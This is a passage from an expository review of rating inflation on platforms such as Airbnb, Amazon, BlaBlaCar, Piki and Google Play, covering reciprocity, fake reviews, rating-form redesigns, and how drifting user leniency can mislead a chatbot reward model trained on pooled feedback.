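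So the exchange of ratings accounts for only a small part of the high scores on Airbnb. It cannot have caused the rise in the labour market, where the platform revealed both ratings simultaneously from the start. Broader reciprocity may matter more. A guest who enjoyed a long breakfast with the host may feel ungrateful giving 3 stars, and hiding the host's review does not remove that feeling. In the model, this feeling would be part of the reflected cost.

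Reciprocity can also improve the stay. *You get what you give*, a study of Airbnb, describes hosts and guests who put in more effort when the other side does, and finds that more reciprocal hosts receive higher ratings. If these hosts offer better stays, their scores reflect more satisfaction rather than lower standards. Workers and employers in the labour market could also have put in more effort over time, which could have contributed to the more favourable comments. That would not explain why employers gave more stars when they wrote the same comments.

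### What platforms gain from high scores

A platform that takes a share of every sale may earn more if its sellers look good. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) models a market where some sellers deliver the goods and others keep the money. The platform labels each seller "good" or "bad", but the labels can be wrong. Buyers know how reliable the labels are, and sellers gradually adopt whichever behaviour earns more.

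For example, suppose the platform labels 90% of the honest sellers "good". A purchase from an honest seller is worth 0.85 to the buyer and 0.85 to the seller before commission. A cheat gains 1 from a sale, and the buyer loses 1. The commission is 0.72 per sale. If the platform labels 10% of the cheats "good", 91.5% of visits end in a sale in this model. If it labels 40% of them "good", this rises to 91.9% and the platform makes slightly more money, but the average buyer's gain per visit falls from 0.69 to 0.62.

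The platform can label only some of the cheats "good" without driving out honest sellers. Honest sellers earn less per sale than cheats, so they stay only if their better labels bring them enough extra customers. In the example, once the platform labels more than 42% of the cheats "good", honest sellers can no longer compete, and buyers stop buying.

Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin also consider platforms that must pay to change the accuracy of their labels. In many cases, such a platform earns the most by paying to make cheats look better. This incentive weakens if the platform can set its own commission. A high commission leaves honest sellers with little profit, so the platform needs more accurate labels to keep them.

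In *What's in an Airbnb Five-Star Rating?*, Decker (2022) fits a model of platform incentives to Airbnb, where over 71% of listings in the United States displayed 5 stars in 2019. He calculates that grouping all adequate listings in the top category makes customers willing to consider more of them, which raises Airbnb's market share and profits.

Both models show that a platform can benefit from high scores, but not that it caused them. In Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's model, the platform assigns the labels, so the model cannot explain why a person who used to give 3 stars now gives 5. In the labour market data, employers chose the scores, and the platform introduced private feedback because it expected employers to be more candid there. More likely, platforms tolerate inflation once raters have started it. They also decide how much depends on a score, which can affect how lenient raters are.

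### Rewards for top scores

Many platforms give sellers a badge or a higher place in search results if their average rating is high enough. Airbnb, for example, requires an average of at least 4.8 for its "Superhost" status, among other conditions. Such rewards give sellers a reason to buy favourable reviews.

*Suspicious Perfection* (Nguyen, 2026) models sellers who can pay to raise their displayed score, at a cost that depends on how many fake 5-star reviews they need. Averages of 4.95 or higher are displayed as 5.0. To reach that score, a seller whose honest average is 4.9 needs one fake review for each honest one, while a seller with an honest average of 4.4 needs eleven for each honest one.

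In Nguyen's numerical example, half of all sellers are high-quality, and 12% would display a 5.0 rating if nobody cheated. With cheating but no special reward for a perfect score, 15.7% display it. When Nguyen adds a bonus for 5.0 worth twice the largest possible gain from buyers' trust, the share rises to 50.2%, even though seller quality is the same in all three cases.

Buyers in the model know that sellers cheat, so they discount the scores. With the bonus, a seller displaying 5.0 has a 65% chance of being high-quality, while one displaying 4.9 has an 80% chance. Only 5.0 brings the bonus, so few sellers pay to reach 4.9, even though it takes far fewer fake reviews. Nguyen proves that, under his assumptions, a score can be less credible than the one just below it only if it earns an extra reward. He chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and does not estimate how often sellers cheat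 on any real site.

Comparing stars with comments would not easily detect bought reviews, because a seller who pays for 5 stars can usually get enthusiastic text as well. The method would then count the fake praise as satisfaction. Bought reviews are unlikely to have affected the labour market much, because an employer there can rate a freelancer only after a contract, and larger contracts count more towards the freelancer's average. They could be a serious problem on a site where anyone can post a review.

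Rewarding workers for good ratings can also make honest raters more lenient, even if nobody buys a review. In the worked example of the reflected-cost model, suppose the platform gives every worker with a good rating a badge that brings in an extra 0.2 per job. A worker who gets a bad rating now loses the badge as well as the wage difference. The share of employers willing to report a bad job falls from 43% to 25%, and good ratings rise from 78% to 88%.

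## Why do ratings of many products fall over time?

Ratings of a typical new book on Amazon start high and drop within a few months, whereas average scores rose in all five marketplaces that Filippas and colleagues examined, where people rate sellers, hosts and workers. Reluctance to harm someone cannot explain a drop, so researchers have looked at who buys first, what later buyers can learn from earlier reviews, and who chooses to post a review.

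### Fans buy first

Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, analysed 135,485 Amazon reviews of 2,203 hardback books that came out between January 2000 and February 2004. They followed each book until its paperback edition appeared or their data ended in July 2004. For each day with new reviews, they calculated the running average, meaning the average of all the book's reviews so far. The curve that best fits the whole sample is

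$$\bar R(T) = 3.89 + 0.42\,e^{-0.156\,T}$$

where *T* is the number of weeks since release, and each book also has a constant of its own that moves the whole curve up or down. The average starts at 4.31 stars, loses half of its excess in about four and a half weeks, and is at 3.98 after ten. New reviews fall faster than this, because the running average still includes the early ones. If reviews arrived at a steady rate, those from the tenth week would average only about 3.84.

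Li and Hitt explain the fall with a model in which buyers can judge some features of a book, such as its author, before buying it, and others only by reading it. People who like the author buy early. If they also tend to enjoy the content more than others do, the early reviews will overstate how much other readers would enjoy the book, even though every review is honest.

Suppose a novelist's fans give her new book 4.5 stars on average and other readers give it 3.0. In the first month, fans write 80% of the reviews, so the average across all reviews is 4.2. A year later, fans write only 30% of the new reviews, so the average of those is 3.45. Neither group has changed its opinion, so the drop of 0.75 stars is entirely a composition effect, caused by the change in who writes reviews. With a hundred reviews from each period, the average of all 200 would be about 3.8.

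Early buyers can also be harder to please than later ones, in which case ratings should rise. Li and Hitt give the example of commercial software whose first users are particularly sensitive to defects. When they fitted a separate curve to each book, ratings fell significantly for 71% of the books, rose significantly for 18% and showed no significant trend for 11%. The first two percentages probably overstate the number of real trends, because successive running averages include most of the same reviews, so a few unusually good or bad early scores can look like a trend. But these chance effects would largely cancel out across 2,203 books and could not easily lower the average by 0.4 stars.

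The curve was virtually the same without the first five reviews of each book, which the author's friends might have written. Ratings were also more likely to fall if the author had already published many hardbacks. This supports the explanation that fans tend to review first, although the number of earlier books is a rough measure of how many fans an author has.

For 427 books, the average rating dropped below its eventual level before recovering. This dip typically lasted from the 6th to the 19th week and was about 0.16 stars deep. Li and Hitt believe that other readers had trusted the fans' reviews, bought a book that did not suit them, and then left low ratings. They estimate that each title had about 135 of these mistaken purchases in the first six weeks.

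Sales data support the idea that shoppers do not fully correct for early enthusiasm. Li and Hitt estimated weekly sales from Amazon's sales ranks and found that sales were 12% higher when a book's rating was temporarily 0.23 stars too high. A seller would have had to cut the price of a book by $4.71, from the average of $17.24, to get the same increase. Early enthusiasm can therefore also cause real disappointment among later buyers, so not all of the fall comes from a change in who is rating.

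### A review's order and its date

A book's hundredth reviewer writes later than its first, and could read 99 other reviews before buying. In *Sequential and Temporal Dynamics of Online Opinion*, Godes and Silva (2012) separated the effect of time from the effect of the number of earlier reviews for top-selling books on Amazon. This is possible because books collect reviews at different speeds. After six months, one book may have 200 reviews and another only 20.

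Godes and Silva found that each review of a book gave, on average, a lower rating than the one before it, even after they controlled for time, differences between books and each reviewer's general tendencies.

Ratings fell the longer a book had been available, but after adjusting for the calendar date, they rose with time. For example, suppose a book averages 4.2 stars in 2000 and 4.1 in 2002, while ratings across the whole site fall by 0.2. The book's rating fell by 0.1 less than the site's, so its age seems to have added 0.1. An increase with age would fit the rise in scores for older films on Netflix, which Koren attributed to viewers choosing them more carefully.

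But a book's age is the calendar date minus its release date, so the calculation needs an assumption about how books from different years compare in quality. The site's average could have fallen because the books released in 2002 were worse. If so, the older book's drop from 4.2 to 4.1 might be due to its age after all.

Godes and Silva found some support for the idea that as reviews accumulate, readers become less able to judge which ones are relevant to them, as well as for existing theories about why people post. For example, the first ten reviewers of a thriller may all be keen thriller readers, and a shopper can tell from their comments whether she shares their taste. After 300 reviews from students, romance readers and people who got the book as a present, she may just look at the average and guess. Godes and Silva argue that when earlier reviewers differ greatly, more reviews may lead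 to more mistaken purchases and lower ratings. These ratings would correctly report lower satisfaction, even though the book and the readers' standards had stayed the same.

The order effect remains after adjusting for each reviewer's general tendencies, so it cannot come only from more habitually strict reviewers arriving later. Fans could still contribute to it, because someone who gives this author 5 stars and most others 3 is not generous overall, and the adjustment would not remove their enthusiasm for this author.

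*The Groupon Effect on Yelp Ratings* (2012) shows a similar early decline for local businesses. Among 663 businesses with at least 100 reviews each, average ratings fell from earlier to later reviews. Among 3,534 businesses, they fell with time since the first review. These are simple averages, so they are weaker evidence about the cause. Luck may explain some of the decline among the 663 businesses. A restaurant whose first few customers happen to love it attracts more diners, so it is more likely to reach 100 reviews, and its later ratings then drop back to normal.

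Unlike a printed book, a restaurant can also get worse. *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings* (Dai, Jin and colleagues, 2012) therefore uses a model of Yelp reviews that allows for changes in quality, as well as for the strictness of reviewers and the influence of earlier reviews.

### Who still posts when reviews disagree

Few customers post ratings. According to Moe, Netzer and Schweidel, in *Social Media Analytics*, people with positive opinions post most often, followed by those with negative opinions and then those with moderate opinions. This helps explain why product ratings are mostly high, but not why they fall over time.

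Moe and Schweidel (2012), in *Online Product Opinions*, model whether each customer posts a rating and what score they give, and estimate how earlier ratings influence both decisions. *What Influences Customers' Online Comments*, a summary of this line of research in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes data from a popular online retailer, with ratings of 200 products by 2,436 people.

Customers were more likely to post when existing ratings were favourable, and less likely when they were unfavourable. People who seldom posted tended to follow existing opinion, while frequent posters tried to stand out from it, usually by being more critical. Moe and Schweidel call the most active critics "activists". Disagreement among earlier ratings made occasional posters post less and activists post more.

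Suppose a kettle has 900 casual customers who would give it 4.5 stars and 100 activists who would give it 3. If everyone posted, the average would be 4.35. At first, 5% of the casual customers and 20% of the activists post, and the average is 4.04. Once disagreement appears, only 1% of the casual customers but 30% of the activists post, so the new ratings average 3.35. If the activists also take off half a star to distinguish themselves, that average falls to 2.96.

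The drop from 4.04 to 3.35 is a composition effect. The further drop to 2.96 comes from activists giving fewer stars for the same satisfaction, which is the reverse of the employers' leniency in the labour market.

In simulations, Moe and Schweidel found that two groups of customers with the same median opinion can produce very different ratings over time if one group contains a core of activists. Moe and colleagues also report that opinions declined fastest in discussion forums, where people interact a great deal, and did not decline on blogs, where they interact least. This is some further evidence that early adopters' enthusiasm is not the only cause of falling ratings. If it were, blogs would probably have shown a decline too, although bloggers may differ from forum users in other ways.

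### Do people inflate product ratings less?

If reluctance to harm people drives inflation, as in the reflected-cost model, ratings of products should inflate less than ratings of people. The distributions of scores seem consistent with this. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) cites a study in which almost 95% of Airbnb hosts averaged at least 4.5 stars, and Filippas and colleagues cite one in which nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017 got 5 stars. Amazon's product ratings, by contrast, have their largest peak at 5 stars but also a small one at 1 star.

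This comparison is imperfect because the Airbnb figure describes each host's overall record, while the Amazon peaks describe single ratings, which naturally vary more. People may also agree more about whether a taxi ride was satisfactory than about whether a novel was good.

The wine site Vivino allows a better test because its users also write comments, which can be compared with their star ratings. ZEW's *More High-Star Ratings in Product Reviews* describes a study of over five million Vivino reviews from 2014 to 2020. The average rating rose from 3.67 to 3.86 stars, while the quality assessments in the text changed little. If the whole rise was inflation, ratings inflated by about 0.03 stars a year. The main estimate for the labour market, 0.61 stars in nine years, is about twice that rate.

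Two sites are not enough to establish a general difference, but the result fits the prediction. It also suggests that ratings can inflate without much reflected cost, since few wine drinkers ever deal with the winemaker. Practice may partly explain the inflation, as it may have for the Amazon reviewers whom O'Connor and Cheema followed. On Vivino, both experts and other users gave more stars over time, but the study defined experts by signs such as their number of followers, so this does not directly test the effect of practice.

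Product averages can also rise because rating gets easier. In autumn 2019, Amazon began to accept star ratings without a written review. Marketplace Pulse's *Products on Amazon Are Getting More Reviews and Higher Ratings* reports that the average for Apple's AirPods earphones then rose from 4.3 to 4.6. By then, only 9,000 of their more than 29,000 ratings included text. If the written reviews still averaged 4.3, the ratings without text must have averaged about 4.7. By October 2020, according to Marketplace Pulse's *Products on Amazon Have a Lot More Reviews*, the earphones averaged 4.8, and nearly 90% of their ratings had no text.

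Ratings without text are probably higher because disappointed customers will take the trouble to write a review, while satisfied ones will only tap a star. Marketplace Pulse's *More Reviews on Amazon as a Result of the New “Ratings” System* predicted higher averages for this reason. An analyst in Financial Advisor's *Amazon Fake Reviews Reach Holiday Season Levels During Pandemic* put the average at about 4.6 for ratings without text and 4.3 when Amazon required a comment. Fraud may have contributed to the difference, since the analyst warned that fake ratings are harder to recognise without text. Neither explanation requires honest customers to have changed their standards.

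Product ratings did not rise in every dataset. Scores on MovieLens stayed steady, and *Cross-Domain Consumer Review Analysis* (2022) found that negative reviews had increased more than positive ones on IMDB, Yelp and Amazon. The paper concluded that people had become more critical, but the same counts could arise if dissatisfied customers had become more likely to post.

### Falling books on a rising site

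Every book's ratings can fall while a site's overall average rises. In an invented example, one book comes out each year, and every book gets the same number of reviews each year. Growing leniency among readers raises ratings by 0.2 stars a year, but each book also loses 0.3 stars a year because its fans reviewed it first, so its ratings fall by a net 0.1 stars a year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
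|---|---|---|---|
| Book from year 1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Book from year 2 | – | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Book from year 3 | – | – | 4.4 |
| All reviews written that year | 4.00 | 4.05 | 4.10 |

Someone who followed only the first book would conclude that readers were getting stricter. In fact they were becoming more lenient, but the site's average rises by only 0.05 stars a year, a quarter of the true change in leniency, because older books make up a growing share of the reviews.

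If people stop reviewing each book after three years, the share of older books stops growing in year 4. The three books under review that year average 4.0, 4.3 and 4.6, and the site's average jumps from 4.10 to 4.30. Readers seem to be growing more lenient four times as fast as before, although their standards are still changing at the same rate.

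## Can a different rating form stop the inflation?

A platform can change what it asks in its rating form and how it uses the answers, but it can't do much about how kind its users are. A new form may lower scores without making them more informative, or it may work only until people get used to it. It may also make new scores impossible to compare with old ones.

### Words instead of numbers

In *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, Garg and Johari (2019) analyse a randomised trial in the same labour market that Filippas and colleagues had studied. For 90 days in the summer of 2018, the platform added an optional, private question to its feedback form, keeping all the existing questions. It randomly assigned employers to one of six versions of the new question or to a control group without it. Only employers who had already closed at least two jobs took part, and about 67,000 of them submitted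 feedback.

Each version had six possible answers, which count from 0 for the worst to 5 for the best.

| What the question asked | Answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | Numbers from 0 to 5 | 4.59 |
| Overall rating | Terrible, Mediocre, Good, Great, Phenomenal, Best possible freelancer! | 3.65 |
| Comparison with other freelancers hired | From "Worst Freelancer I've Hired" to "Best Freelancer I've Hired" | 3.76 |
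| The same, with a note that the answer would not affect the freelancer's score | The same | 3.78 |
| The same comparison, without the note | The same, in random order | 3.46 |
| Comparison with expectations | From "Much worse than I expected" to "Beyond what I could have expected" | 3.34 |

On the numeric scale, 80.6% of the answers were a 5, while at most 35.8% of those on the verbal scales were the top answer. The first two versions asked the same question, so the difference between them must come from the answer options.

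Garg and Johari suggest that people dislike feeling dishonest. An employer can give mediocre work a 5 without feeling dishonest, because 5 has come to mean "acceptable", but would have to lie to call the same freelancer the best they had ever hired. In the reflected-cost model, such wording raises *b*, the benefit of telling the truth.

The numeric answers were private too, and most were still perfect. Telling employers that the answer would not affect the freelancer's score also made almost no difference. These employers had little reason to fear harming anyone, so habit seems to explain much of the crowding at 5. However, employers were still somewhat lenient with the new wording. When comparing freelancers with others, they rated over 80% "Above Average" or better, which is unlikely to be accurate unless the remaining few were far worse than the rest.

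The verbal answers were also more informative. Employers who gave a freelancer the top number rehired them at 1.18 times the average rate, while those who chose "Best Freelancer I've Hired" did so at 1.56 times the average rate. Part of this difference is automatic, because a label given to fewer freelancers usually identifies a better group. But four fifths of the numeric ratings fell into one group, and the verbal scales divided that group in a way that predicted rehiring. The numeric scale did identify bad matches well, since employers almost never rehired anyone they had rated below 5.

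To compare the scales more formally, Garg and Johari estimated each freelancer's quality from ratings in the other versions of the trial. They then calculated how quickly each scale would put freelancers in the right order. Let $W_k$ be the share of pairs in the right order after *k* ratings each, minus the share in the wrong order. For large *k*, the remaining error shrinks roughly as

$$1 - W_k \approx e^{-rk}$$

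where *r* depends on the scale. If one scale has twice the *r* of another, it needs about half as many ratings to reach the same accuracy. Every verbal scale had a higher *r* than the numeric one. These estimates are noisy, because many freelancers had only about three ratings from which to judge their quality.

The researchers also looked for the best number of points to assign to each answer. On the numeric scale, the best value for the second-highest answer was 3.45 points instead of 4, because a rating of 4 indicated a worse result than the number suggests. Adjusting the points helped much less than improving the wording.

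Some platforms don't want finer distinctions. Garg and Johari note that a taxi service may only need to find its bad drivers, and that asking passengers to compare drivers with the average could put needless pressure on good ones. Lyft describes 4 stars as "OK, could have been better", which teaches passengers to give 5 for any ordinary ride.

### Would the lower scores last?

The average answer did not visibly rise over the 90 days. By contrast, scores on the platform's original numeric scale rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 in the three months after its launch in 2007.

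This comparison favors the verbal scales, because the 2007 scores were public and affected freelancers' chances of finding work, while the new answers had no such consequences. Private scores in the same market had risen after the platform started publishing them, even though it published them in batches that hid who gave which score. Garg and Johari acknowledge that answers to their verbal question could also rise if the platform began to use it.

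Employers who answered often did become more generous. In three of the five verbal versions, each earlier answer was associated with an increase of 0.008 to 0.014 points in the next one. At that rate, an employer would be roughly a full point more generous after 100 ratings. The versions with adjectives and with randomly ordered answers showed no clear increase, but the uncertainty is large. For the adjectives, the data are compatible with a rise of up to 0.8 points over 100 ratings.

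The verbal scales may not inflate much more slowly than the public stars did. Employers in the trial averaged 2.8 jobs in 90 days, so they would need almost nine years to give 100 ratings, the number over which the verbal ratings would rise by a point. The public stars rose by 1.1 in about the same time. However, this projection goes far beyond what a 90-day trial can establish.

Asking employers to compare each freelancer with their other hires should, if anything, have produced fewer top answers over time. If the quality of an employer's hires does not change, the tenth freelancer has a one-in-ten chance of being the best so far, and the hundredth has a one-in-a-hundred chance. Employers who gave higher ratings on this scale over time were either hiring better people or using the words more loosely.

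Garg and Johari expect averages to stay low as long as new employers keep arriving. But Filippas and colleagues found that first-time employers' star ratings rose almost as much as everyone else's, so newcomers can learn to rate leniently before they rate anyone. The verbal scales start with lower scores and distinguish more finely among good freelancers, which is useful even if the scores later rise. If they do, a platform might have to change the wording again.

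Each change of wording would make scores harder to compare over time. The trial avoided this by asking the old questions alongside the new one, so the platform could see how many stars and which words the same employer chose for the same job. Garg and Johari recommend running both systems until the old ratings are too old to matter. Running both is harder for a site that asks only one question, because a second question means more work for the rater.

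### What new labels did on a ridesharing site

The French ridesharing site BlaBlaCar changed its rating form twice. Until February 2014, it asked users only whether they would travel with the person again. It then introduced five stars with verbal labels, the highest being *Extraordinaire* ("extraordinary"). In 2016 it changed this label to *Parfait* ("perfect"), and the one below it from *Excellent* to *Très bien* ("very good").

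Lambin and Palikot (2026), in *Fighting discrimination with reputation*, compared the ratings with the text of the reviews, using a language program that estimates how many stars a text's tone suggests. The average rating shifted sharply each time the form changed, while the average tone of the text rose only slightly and smoothly. The rides had therefore probably not changed much. People seem more willing to call a pleasant ride "perfect" than "extraordinary."

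Two new labels can be enough to change an average rating. This makes Koren's guess about new wording on Netflix in 2004 more plausible, but it does not show that Netflix changed its labels.

Lambin and Palikot measured how informative each form was by how well a single rating predicted the average tone of the driver's next ten reviews. They used ratings of drivers who already had at least twenty reviews.

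| Rating form | Period | Variation in later reviews that one rating explains |
|---|---|---|
| Would travel again or not | Until February 2014 | 0.5% |
| Five stars, "extraordinary" at the top | August 2014 to January 2016 | 2.1% |
| Five stars, "perfect" at the top | From March 2016 | 3.7% |

All three figures are low, partly because one ride is weak evidence about a driver and partly because tone is an imprecise sign of satisfaction. But the new labels raised the share by about three quarters. The improvement is visible at the top of the scale, where most ratings are. With the old labels, later reviews were only 0.016 points more favourable in tone after a 5 than after a 4, compared with 0.035 points with the new labels.

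So the second change made ratings both higher and more informative. Lower scores are useful only if they separate good experiences from better ones, and "extraordinary" and "excellent" apparently did not do this well. Garg and Johari also tried their method on a separate rating task and found that similar-looking scales could perform very differently. A platform would have to test its labels, because it cannot reliably predict which will work.

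The evidence from BlaBlaCar is weaker than evidence from a trial would be, because everyone got the new form at once. Ratings could have become better at predicting later reviews for reasons other than the labels, such as drivers differing more in quality in later years or reviewers starting to write more revealing comments. The figure for the binary form is also based on only 7,603 ratings, compared with almost two million for the last form.

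The effect of the wording seems to have lasted, since averages stayed fairly stable within each period, including about three years with the final labels. But the changes made new scores no longer comparable with older ones. BlaBlaCar converted the old binary answers into 1s and 5s on drivers' profiles, so a driver with 20 old positive answers and 20 new ratings averaging 4.4 would have a displayed score of 4.7, while an equally good newcomer would have 4.4. Lambin and Palikot avoided the problem by using only ratings from the last period in their main analysis.

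### Making people wait before they can give a high score

Piki, a music app, changed how much effort a rating takes instead of changing the wording. It plays 30-second clips, and users must choose "dislike", "like" or "super-like" before they hear the next song. Until February 2021, they could choose immediately. Then Piki began to unlock "dislike" after 3 seconds, "like" after 6 and "super-like" after 12.

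*Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared the six months before the change with the six months after. It predicted each rating from the user's average rating of other songs and other users' average rating of the same song. The table shows how much the predicted rating rises when one of these averages is one standard deviation higher, with "dislike" counted as 0, "like" as 1 and "super-like" as 2.

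| | Before the timers | After |
|---|---|---|
| The user's average is higher | 0.278 | 0.279 |
| The song's average is higher | 0.065 | 0.114 |

Before the change, the user's general generosity mattered more than four times as much as the song, compared with about two and a half times as much afterwards. The share of users who liked every song they heard fell from about 10% to 3%.

A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, and the users were not all the same people, with 396 in the first period and 1,071 in the second. Shahout and colleagues also report a randomised trial in which "like" became available after 3, 6 or 9 seconds, while the other two delays stayed the same. The song's coefficient was 0.132 with the shortest wait and 0.168 with the longest, so the trial supports a smaller effect in the same direction. But songs' averages over many ratings did not differ significantly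 between the groups.

The longest wait reduced the number of likes, but it also unintentionally turned many of them into super-likes. After waiting nine seconds for "like", users could get "super-like" by waiting only three more. A delay can therefore move users to the top score, depending on which buttons it separates.

Piki's timers may have worked partly because they made users hear more of each song, which helps them judge it. Piki also pays some users small amounts for rating, and the timers slowed down people who clicked through the clips for money. A site that does not pay its raters might therefore gain less from timers. The waiting did not seem to discourage people from rating, as the typical user rated about the same number of songs in each group of the trial.

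It is less clear that listeners got better recommendations. In a simulation with scores distributed as in the trial, the shortest wait produced the best recommendations, the opposite of what the coefficients suggest. However, the simulated users were all equally generous, so the simulation left out the timers' main benefit, which was reducing differences in generosity.

The timers also made old and new ratings hard to compare. Users who are generous one month are normally generous the next, but this relationship weakened in the month of the launch because some people's ratings changed much more than others'. Subtracting the same amount from everyone's old ratings would not correct for this.

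### Netflix's thumbs

In April 2017, Netflix replaced its five stars with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, for reasons other than making kind raters stricter. In Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, a product director explains that stars confused many members. Shopping and review sites count a person's stars towards a public average, whereas Netflix used them to choose what to recommend to that person. According to Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017), another executive saw a large gap between how people rated titles and what they watched. He gave the example of someone who would give five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler film.

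Such a viewer may be rating how admirable a film is rather than how much they want to see more like it. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a more direct way to say whether they want more. In tests, thumbs also tripled the number of ratings. A choice between two thumbs can convey at most 1 bit of information and a choice between five stars at most 2.3 bits, so the extra ratings could make up for the coarser scale. Some of them could also come from people who never bothered with stars, whose tastes may be different.

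Netflix gives no figures on whether thumbs predicted viewing better or whether people kept using them the same way. On BlaBlaCar, the two-step scale was the least informative, but that may be because hardly anyone has a ride bad enough to refuse another. Viewers dislike many films, so a two-step scale may be more informative for films.

The company said it would keep using members' old star ratings. Five stars clearly correspond to a thumbs-up and one star to a thumbs-down, but three stars are ambiguous, as Koren warned.

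### Using the same ratings differently

A platform can also keep the same rating form and change how it calculates the public score. In May 2019, Google Play announced that it would give more weight to recent ratings instead of showing a lifetime average (Glick, 2019). Developers had asked for a score that reflected the current version of their app. Shopify's app marketplace made the same kind of change a year later (Shopify, *Update to how app ratings are calculated*, 2020).

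Favoring recent ratings helps if users' standards have changed, though Google did it because apps change. Suppose an app has been equally good for ten years, but users gave it an average of 4.0 stars in the first five years and 4.4 in the next five because they had become more lenient. If each half has the same number of ratings, the app's lifetime average is 4.2, while a new app of the same quality averages 4.4. If only recent ratings count, both apps display 4.4.

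Recent ratings still reflect today's inflated standards, however, and the public score now follows any further inflation more quickly. Ratings rose in the labour market even though it also emphasises the last six months. Reweighting doesn't separate apps that all get 5 stars, either. It also relies on fewer ratings, so chance affects the score more. Google's help page *Ratings & Review on the Play Store* makes an exception for apps with very few ratings.

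The original ratings are as comparable as they were before, and Google still shows developers the lifetime average. But displayed scores from before and after August 2019 are not comparable, because the new calculation that reached users that month could change an app's score without anyone rating it differently. Google did not explain the weights, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Google Play ratings system overhauled to account for recent scores*, so outsiders could not convert one kind of score into the other.

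In 2021, Google also announced separate scores for each country and, later, each type of device (Grinsted, Lin and Koh, 2021, *Making Ratings and Reviews better for users and developers*). Separate scores reduce composition effects, such as a fault in one country lowering an app's score everywhere. Google promised at least ten weeks' notice to developers whose score would change by more than 0.2 stars on any type of device in an important market. Anyone comparing displayed scores from before and after the change would need to know about these shifts too.

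The 2019 announcement also introduced suggested replies, which made it easier for developers to answer reviews and may have added a new source of drift. Glick reported that users raised their rating by 0.7 stars on average after a developer replied. Some may have been more satisfied because the developer solved their problem. Others may just have felt less willing to leave a harsh score once a person had answered them.

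Another way to use existing ratings is to rely on strict raters, who give high scores less often. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* tests this on Yelp restaurant reviews. It defines strict raters as the quarter of users with the lowest average ratings, below 3.38 stars, and lenient raters as the quarter with the highest, above 4.33. Both groups include only people who had rated at least five restaurants.

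For each of 3,146 restaurants with many reviews, the researchers repeatedly drew 20 ratings from strict raters and 20 from lenient raters, and used each set to predict the restaurant's overall Yelp score. The strict raters' ratings put 59% of the highest-scoring restaurants in the right category, compared with 49% for the lenient raters' ratings. For the lowest-scoring restaurants, the figures were 56% and 52%.

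Strict raters use the whole scale almost evenly, while lenient ones give mostly 5s, so it makes sense that 20 strict ratings are more informative than 20 lenient ones. But the test used them to predict the average of all Yelp ratings, including those of the strict raters, and not an independent measure of how good the food was. The test also gave both groups the same number of ratings. A real restaurant with 20 ratings from strict users will have many more from everyone else, and the researchers did not test whether the 20 strict ratings predict better than all the ratings together.

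One proposal is to show a separate "critics" score, based only on strict raters, next to the usual one. This would need no new rating form, and a platform could also calculate it for past years. But choosing strict raters by their lifetime averages could create a false trend on a site where everyone has become more lenient. People who were active only in the early years would look strict even if they had been typical at the time, so the group would contain too many early raters and too few recent ones. Choosing the strictest quarter of raters separately for each year would avoid this, but that quarter might also have become more lenient over time.

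## What does a reward model learn from ratings that have drifted?

A better rating form improves only future ratings. Developers who train a chatbot on user feedback usually have many old ratings too, and they tend to pool them with the new ones. If users became more lenient or stricter while the chatbot's answers were also changing, a reward model trained on the pooled ratings can score a worse kind of answer above a better one.

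### From a log of feedback to a score

Han and colleagues at Meta trained their reward model on examples from a log of chatbot conversations. Each example contains up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's response, and a label of 1 if the user put a heart on the response or 0 if not. Because hearts are rare, the researchers raised the share of responses with hearts to 10% of the training data. This makes the predicted probabilities too high, but it should leave the order of the responses much the same, which is what matters for choosing between them.

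The training program then adjusts a language model to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[y_k\log p_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-p_k)\big]$$

where $y_k$ is the label of example *k* and $p_k$ is the predicted probability of a heart. If ten examples are indistinguishable to the model and three of them have hearts, this quantity is lowest at a prediction of 0.3. The model therefore tends towards the average label of similar examples. A model that predicts stars by minimising squared error does the same with the average rating.

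That average runs over all dates in the log. For answers of kind *x*, the reward model's score is roughly

$$\hat r(x) = \sum_t w_t(x)\,\bar r_t(x)$$

where $\bar r_t(x)$ is the average rating of such answers in period *t*, and $w_t(x)$ is the share of their ratings that come from that period. Anyone who reads $\hat r(x)$ as a measure of quality assumes that the rating standard *g* stayed fixed, so that the same satisfaction always earned the same score. Koren's Netflix model could attribute a generous evening to the user, because it had a separate correction for each user and day. The model that Han and colleagues describe sees only the conversation. If users in general become more generous, it can account for the extra hearts only by giving higher scores to the answers that were common at the time.

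### How the worse answer gets the higher score

Suppose a chatbot writes in two styles, X and Y. It uses mostly X in the first year and mostly Y in the second. Users rate the same number of answers each year, but they are more lenient in the second.

| Style | Share of answers, year 1 | Average rating, year 1 | Share of answers, year 2 | Average rating, year 2 | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
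| X | 80% | 4.0 | 20% | 4.6 | 4.12 |
| Y | 20% | 3.9 | 80% | 4.5 | 4.38 |

X averages 0.1 stars more than Y in both years. But four fifths of X's ratings come from the strict year, so its pooled average is 0.8 × 4.0 + 0.2 × 4.6 = 4.12. Four fifths of Y's ratings come from the lenient year, so its pooled average is 0.2 × 3.9 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 4.38. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A reward model trained on the pooled ratings would score Y 0.26 stars higher than X.

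If *δ* is X's true advantage, *d* is the rise in leniency, and *m* is how much larger the later year's share is among Y's ratings than among X's, the pooled advantage of X is

$$\delta - d\,m = 0.1 - 0.6 \times 0.6 = -0.26$$

The order reverses only if standards shift and the mix of answers also changes. If both styles had been equally common in both years, leniency would have raised their averages by the same amount and X would still be ahead. With the mix in the table, a 0.17-star rise in leniency is enough to reverse the order. Leniency would rise that much in about two and a half years at the pace of the main estimate for the labour market.

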